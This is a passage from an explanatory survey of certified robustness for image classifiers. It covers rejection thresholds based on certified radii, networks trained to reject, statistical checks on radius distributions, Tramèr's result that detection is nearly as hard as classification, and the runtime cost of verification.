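| 0.010 | 3% | 2 levels | 5 levels |
| 0.012 | 8% | 3 levels | 6 levels |
| 0.016 | 24% | 4 levels | 8 levels |

The FGSM steps of 0.05 and 0.1 are about 13 and 26 levels, far outside the guaranteed range. The high rejection rates for those examples are experimental results and might not hold for a different attack.

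On the main CIFAR-10 network, the guarantee requires rejecting a much larger share of valid inputs. To cover a one-level change to every valid input, d must be at least 0.0039. The mean certified radius of the ten valid inputs was 0.0017, so at most four of them can have reached 0.0039, and the test would reject at least six. A threshold of 0.002 would cover a one-level change for the inputs it accepts, but it would still reject at least two of the ten.

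A better verifier would reject fewer inputs, but it would still have to reject those whose true radii are below the threshold. On the ordinary convolutional CIFAR-10 network that Bosman and colleagues attacked, changes of four levels altered the label of 95% of valid inputs. With a threshold of four levels, even a perfect verifier would have to reject all of those inputs, so at most 3% of all images could receive an accepted, correct label. For the less accurate version trained with PGD, the limit is 47%.

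### Networks trained to reject

Leino and colleagues trained networks with this kind of rejection built in. They add a "reject" score to the network's ordinary scores and refuse any input for which it is the highest. Let K_i be an upper limit on how much the score for label i can change per unit of L2 distance. If label j has the highest score, the reject score is

max over i ≠ j of [ y_i + (K_i + K_j) · ε ]

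where y_i is the score for label i and ε is the distance to certify. For example, suppose that the top two scores are 5.0 and 3.0, every K is 2, and ε is 0.3. Within that distance, the top score can fall by at most 0.6 and the other can rise by at most 0.6. The reject score is 3.0 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.2, which is below 5.0, so the network accepts the input. If the second score were 4.0, the reject score would be 5.2 and the network would refuse.

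"Reject" is never the correct answer during training, so the network learns to give correct labels that it can also certify. The table gives the results on four tasks, with one percentage calculated from the other two. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Images | L2 distance certified | Accuracy | Accepted and correct | Valid inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.30 | 99.0% | 95.7% | 3% |
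| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.14 | 35.5% | 22.4% | 37% |

On MNIST, an L2 distance of 0.30 includes every change of up to 0.0107 per pixel. The first network in the table therefore gives slightly more protection than Liu and colleagues' threshold of 0.010, with about the same drawbacks. The network's guarantee also covers larger changes to a few pixels.

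An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network was more accurate, at 85.7%, but this method could not certify any of its labels. The calculated limit on how quickly its scores could change was about ten million, compared with 15.8 for the network trained to reject.

Brau and colleagues review later designs in which no layer can increase the L2 distance between two inputs, so the whole network can't either. The gap between the network's top two scores, divided by √2, is then a certified radius. A gap of 0.5 gives a certified radius of about 0.35.

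Among these designs, a less accurate network can be the better choice. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists the results of AOL, a network from 2022 that is only 71.6% accurate on CIFAR-10. At an L2 distance of 0.14, AOL gives a certified, correct label to 64.0% of images, compared with 58.4% for Leino and colleagues' more accurate network. AOL therefore rejects 11% of its valid inputs, while their network rejects 24%. LipNeXt, a newer design, did better than earlier networks on nearly every measure, but AOL still certified more CIFAR-10 images at the largest distance, 0.42.

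All these guarantees hold only if the limits are calculated correctly. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that Leino and colleagues' method of calculating them is not guaranteed to be sound. Their method estimates how much each layer can stretch a distance by repeating a calculation until the answer settles. If it stops too soon, the estimate can be too low, and inputs can be certified as robust when they are not. The 2025 paper instead calculates the limits after training, with a program that has been proved correct.

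### Adversarial examples with large radii

An attacker who can make larger changes may be able to find adversarial examples that pass the test. Liu and colleagues believe such examples are hard to find on accurate networks, but they did not try an attack designed to find them.

Their own results give some reason for doubt. On the MNIST network with 98.62% accuracy, 5 of the first 100 FGSM examples with a step of 0.1 had certified radii above the threshold of 0.010, even though FGSM isn't designed to produce large radii. An attacker with a copy of the network and the verifier could generate many examples, check each one and submit only those that pass. Raising κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack, as Zhao and colleagues did, is another way to get larger estimated radii.

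Liu and colleagues hoped to make evasion harder by adding a second check, based on the distribution of radii. If the radii of valid inputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), an attacker would have to imitate that distribution as well as produce large radii. They applied a standard test of normality to the certified radii of 100 valid inputs on each network. The test's p-value is the probability of a departure from normality at least as large as the one observed if the radii really are normally distributed.

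The paper reports that 25 of the 34 networks passed, with p-values above 0.05, and nine failed. But its table lists 12 networks with p-values below 0.05 and nine below 0.01, so the reported count fits a cut-off of 0.01. The main MNIST network passed, at 0.828, and the main CIFAR-10 network failed, at 0.005. Passing means only that 100 radii gave no strong evidence against a bell curve.

The second check keeps a window of the radii of 50 recently accepted inputs. It accepts a new input if either of these is true:

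- its certified radius is at least 0.014
- adding it to the window, in place of the oldest entry, lowers the p-value by no more than 0.001

Liu and colleagues tried this on the main MNIST network with 100 valid inputs, one natural error and 400 adversarial examples. When the categories arrived one after another, the check rejected every invalid input and only three valid ones. When the inputs arrived in random order, it rejected five valid inputs on average and apparently accepted 28 adversarial examples, although the paper's wording is ambiguous.

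The first condition alone rejected every invalid input and 13 valid ones. Adding the second condition therefore reduced false alarms but admitted some adversarial examples. The second condition could not have stopped the attacker it was meant for, because an input has to meet only one of the two. Any adversarial example with a radius of at least 0.014 passes, whatever its effect on the distribution. The second condition can also accept inputs with smaller radii, so the check no longer guarantees protection at a distance of 0.014.

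On 11 of the 12 fully connected MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues studied, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution of radii. In such a distribution, the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve, so most radii are fairly small and a few are much larger. Bosman and colleagues note that this contradicts the normal distribution that Liu and colleagues reported. Several of the 12 networks had a mean radius of about 0.067 and a standard deviation of about 0.035. A normal distribution with those values would give almost 3% of images a negative radius, which is impossible.

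The two studies used different networks, and Bosman and colleagues measured nearly exact radii rather than loose lower bounds, so each study's description could fit its own data. The log-normal pattern generally did not hold for convolutional or adversarially trained networks. An operator would therefore have to determine the distribution for each network, and an attacker with a copy of the network could do the same.

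### Detection is almost as hard as classification

Detectors without a proof have a poor record against informed attackers. In 2020, Tramèr and other researchers designed attacks for particular defences and defeated many of them, including detectors that relied on adversarial examples being close to the boundary. These attacks are a reason not to trust a radius test at distances larger than a verifier's proof covers, but they do not affect the proof itself.

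Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a more general reason for caution. Suppose that a detector accepts an unaltered image and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every version of the image within distance ε. Tramèr shows how to build a classifier that never rejects and labels every version of that image within ε/2 correctly:

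1. If the detector accepts the input, return its label.
2. If not, search every point within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and return that point's label.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the original image, which is within ε/2 of the altered one. Any other accepted point the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector must label it correctly. The construction works for any measure of distance, but the search is far too slow to be practical on a neural network.

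Threshold rejection is the reverse construction. It takes a classifier that correctly labels an image and everything within ε/2 of it, and rejects any input within ε/2 of a point the classifier labels differently. The resulting detector withstands changes of up to ε to that image. On Liu and colleagues' MNIST network, the threshold ε/2 is 0.010. Rejection doubles the change the network withstands from 0.010 to 0.020 for the same 95.7% of images, but the network no longer labels the remaining valid inputs.

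For an inaccurate classifier, this means that no rejection rule can replace robustness. Tramèr counts an image as a failure if the detector rejects or mislabels its unaltered version, so a detector that uses the labels of a network with 73.66% accuracy can succeed on at most 73.66% of images. Even a success rate close to that could be implausible. If a rule on the main CIFAR-10 network succeeded on 70% of images against every change of up to 0.1, there would have to be a classifier that labels 70% of images correctly under every change of up to 0.05, or about 13 levels. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 44% at that size.

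Higher accuracy raises the limit on a detector's success but does not guarantee robustness. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, which has one reliable clue and many faint ones, a classifier with 99% accuracy can be right on at most 19% of inputs under shifts of 0.06. By Tramèr's result, a detector that accepts and correctly labels 99% of unaltered inputs can succeed on at most 19% of inputs against changes of up to 0.12. Liu and colleagues' belief about accurate networks is wrong, at least on that problem.

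Tramèr used the reduction to check the published results of 14 detectors. The results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly succeeded on 75% of images at an L2 distance of 2.9. That implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attack at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, which were not adapted to the detector.

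Liu and colleagues also used fixed attacks, but their MNIST results pass this plausibility check. At a threshold of 0.010, the network's error rate was 1.38%, and the detector rejected 3% of valid inputs and missed 5% of FGSM examples with a step of 0.1. If FGSM were the worst possible attack, the detector would succeed on at least 90.6% of images at a distance of 0.1. The implied classifier would have to withstand changes of only 0.05, and Tramèr cites an MNIST classifier with 94% accuracy under changes of 0.25. Passing the check doesn't show that the detector would hold against an informed attacker.

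The reduction does not rule out that very slow classifiers are easier to make robust than fast ones, so a surprising detection result could still be correct. Tramèr doubts this because the main obstacle to robustness appears to be a lack of training data, not computing time. Results for certified detectors and classifiers closely matched the theory. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier was correct on 39% of images under changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector succeeded on 37% under changes of up to 8/255.

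### The cost of checking each input

A deployed system has to run the test on every input. Liu and colleagues' incomplete verifier took 0.2 seconds for a single check at a fixed threshold on the main MNIST network and 1.7 seconds on the main CIFAR-10 network, without a graphics processor. Testing the distribution of radii takes several checks per image because it requires the radius itself.

*A Cascade of Checkers for Run-Time Certification of Local Robustness* describes a way to avoid most of the slow, exact checks by first running two fast ones, one that can prove robustness and one that can disprove it. The exact check is used only for inputs that neither fast check resolves, which was rare in two case studies. An operator who runs out of time can also reject an unresolved input. This may cause a false alarm, but the guarantee still holds.

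Current verifiers can handle much larger networks than verifiers could in 2020. Ladner and colleagues report that 13 tools entered the 2026 verification competition, which α,β-CROWN won. The benchmarks included residual networks with 17 to 19 convolutional layers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. These benchmarks excluded images that a fast incomplete method could verify, so a typical image might take much less time. But a system that needs an immediate answer could not wait 100 seconds for the difficult ones.

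Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, speed up complete verification by grouping images that produce similar activity inside the network. If one proof covers the group, the verifier doesn't have to check each image separately. If the proof fails, the verifier separates an image that may not be robust and continues with the rest. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the method was 2.3 times faster on average and cut the mean total time from 13 hours to 5. It suits a system that receives many images at once better than one that must check each image as it arrives.

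Randomized smoothing avoids a verifier by labelling many noisy copies of each image and taking a majority vote. A more decisive vote can certify a larger distance, although the guarantee holds only with high probability. In Leino and colleagues' tests, certifying the CIFAR-10 test set this way took 36,845 seconds, or about 3.7 seconds per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and reports a nearly tenfold speed-up.

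Leino and colleagues' own network needed only 0.4 seconds for all 10,000 images, because it calculates its limits once, after training, and then does negligible extra work for each new image. This speed requires a network trained for the purpose, and Leino and colleagues found the same kind of limit too loose for L-infinity distances. The method also doesn't extend easily to transformers, because their standard attention layers have no overall limit on how quickly the output can change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.
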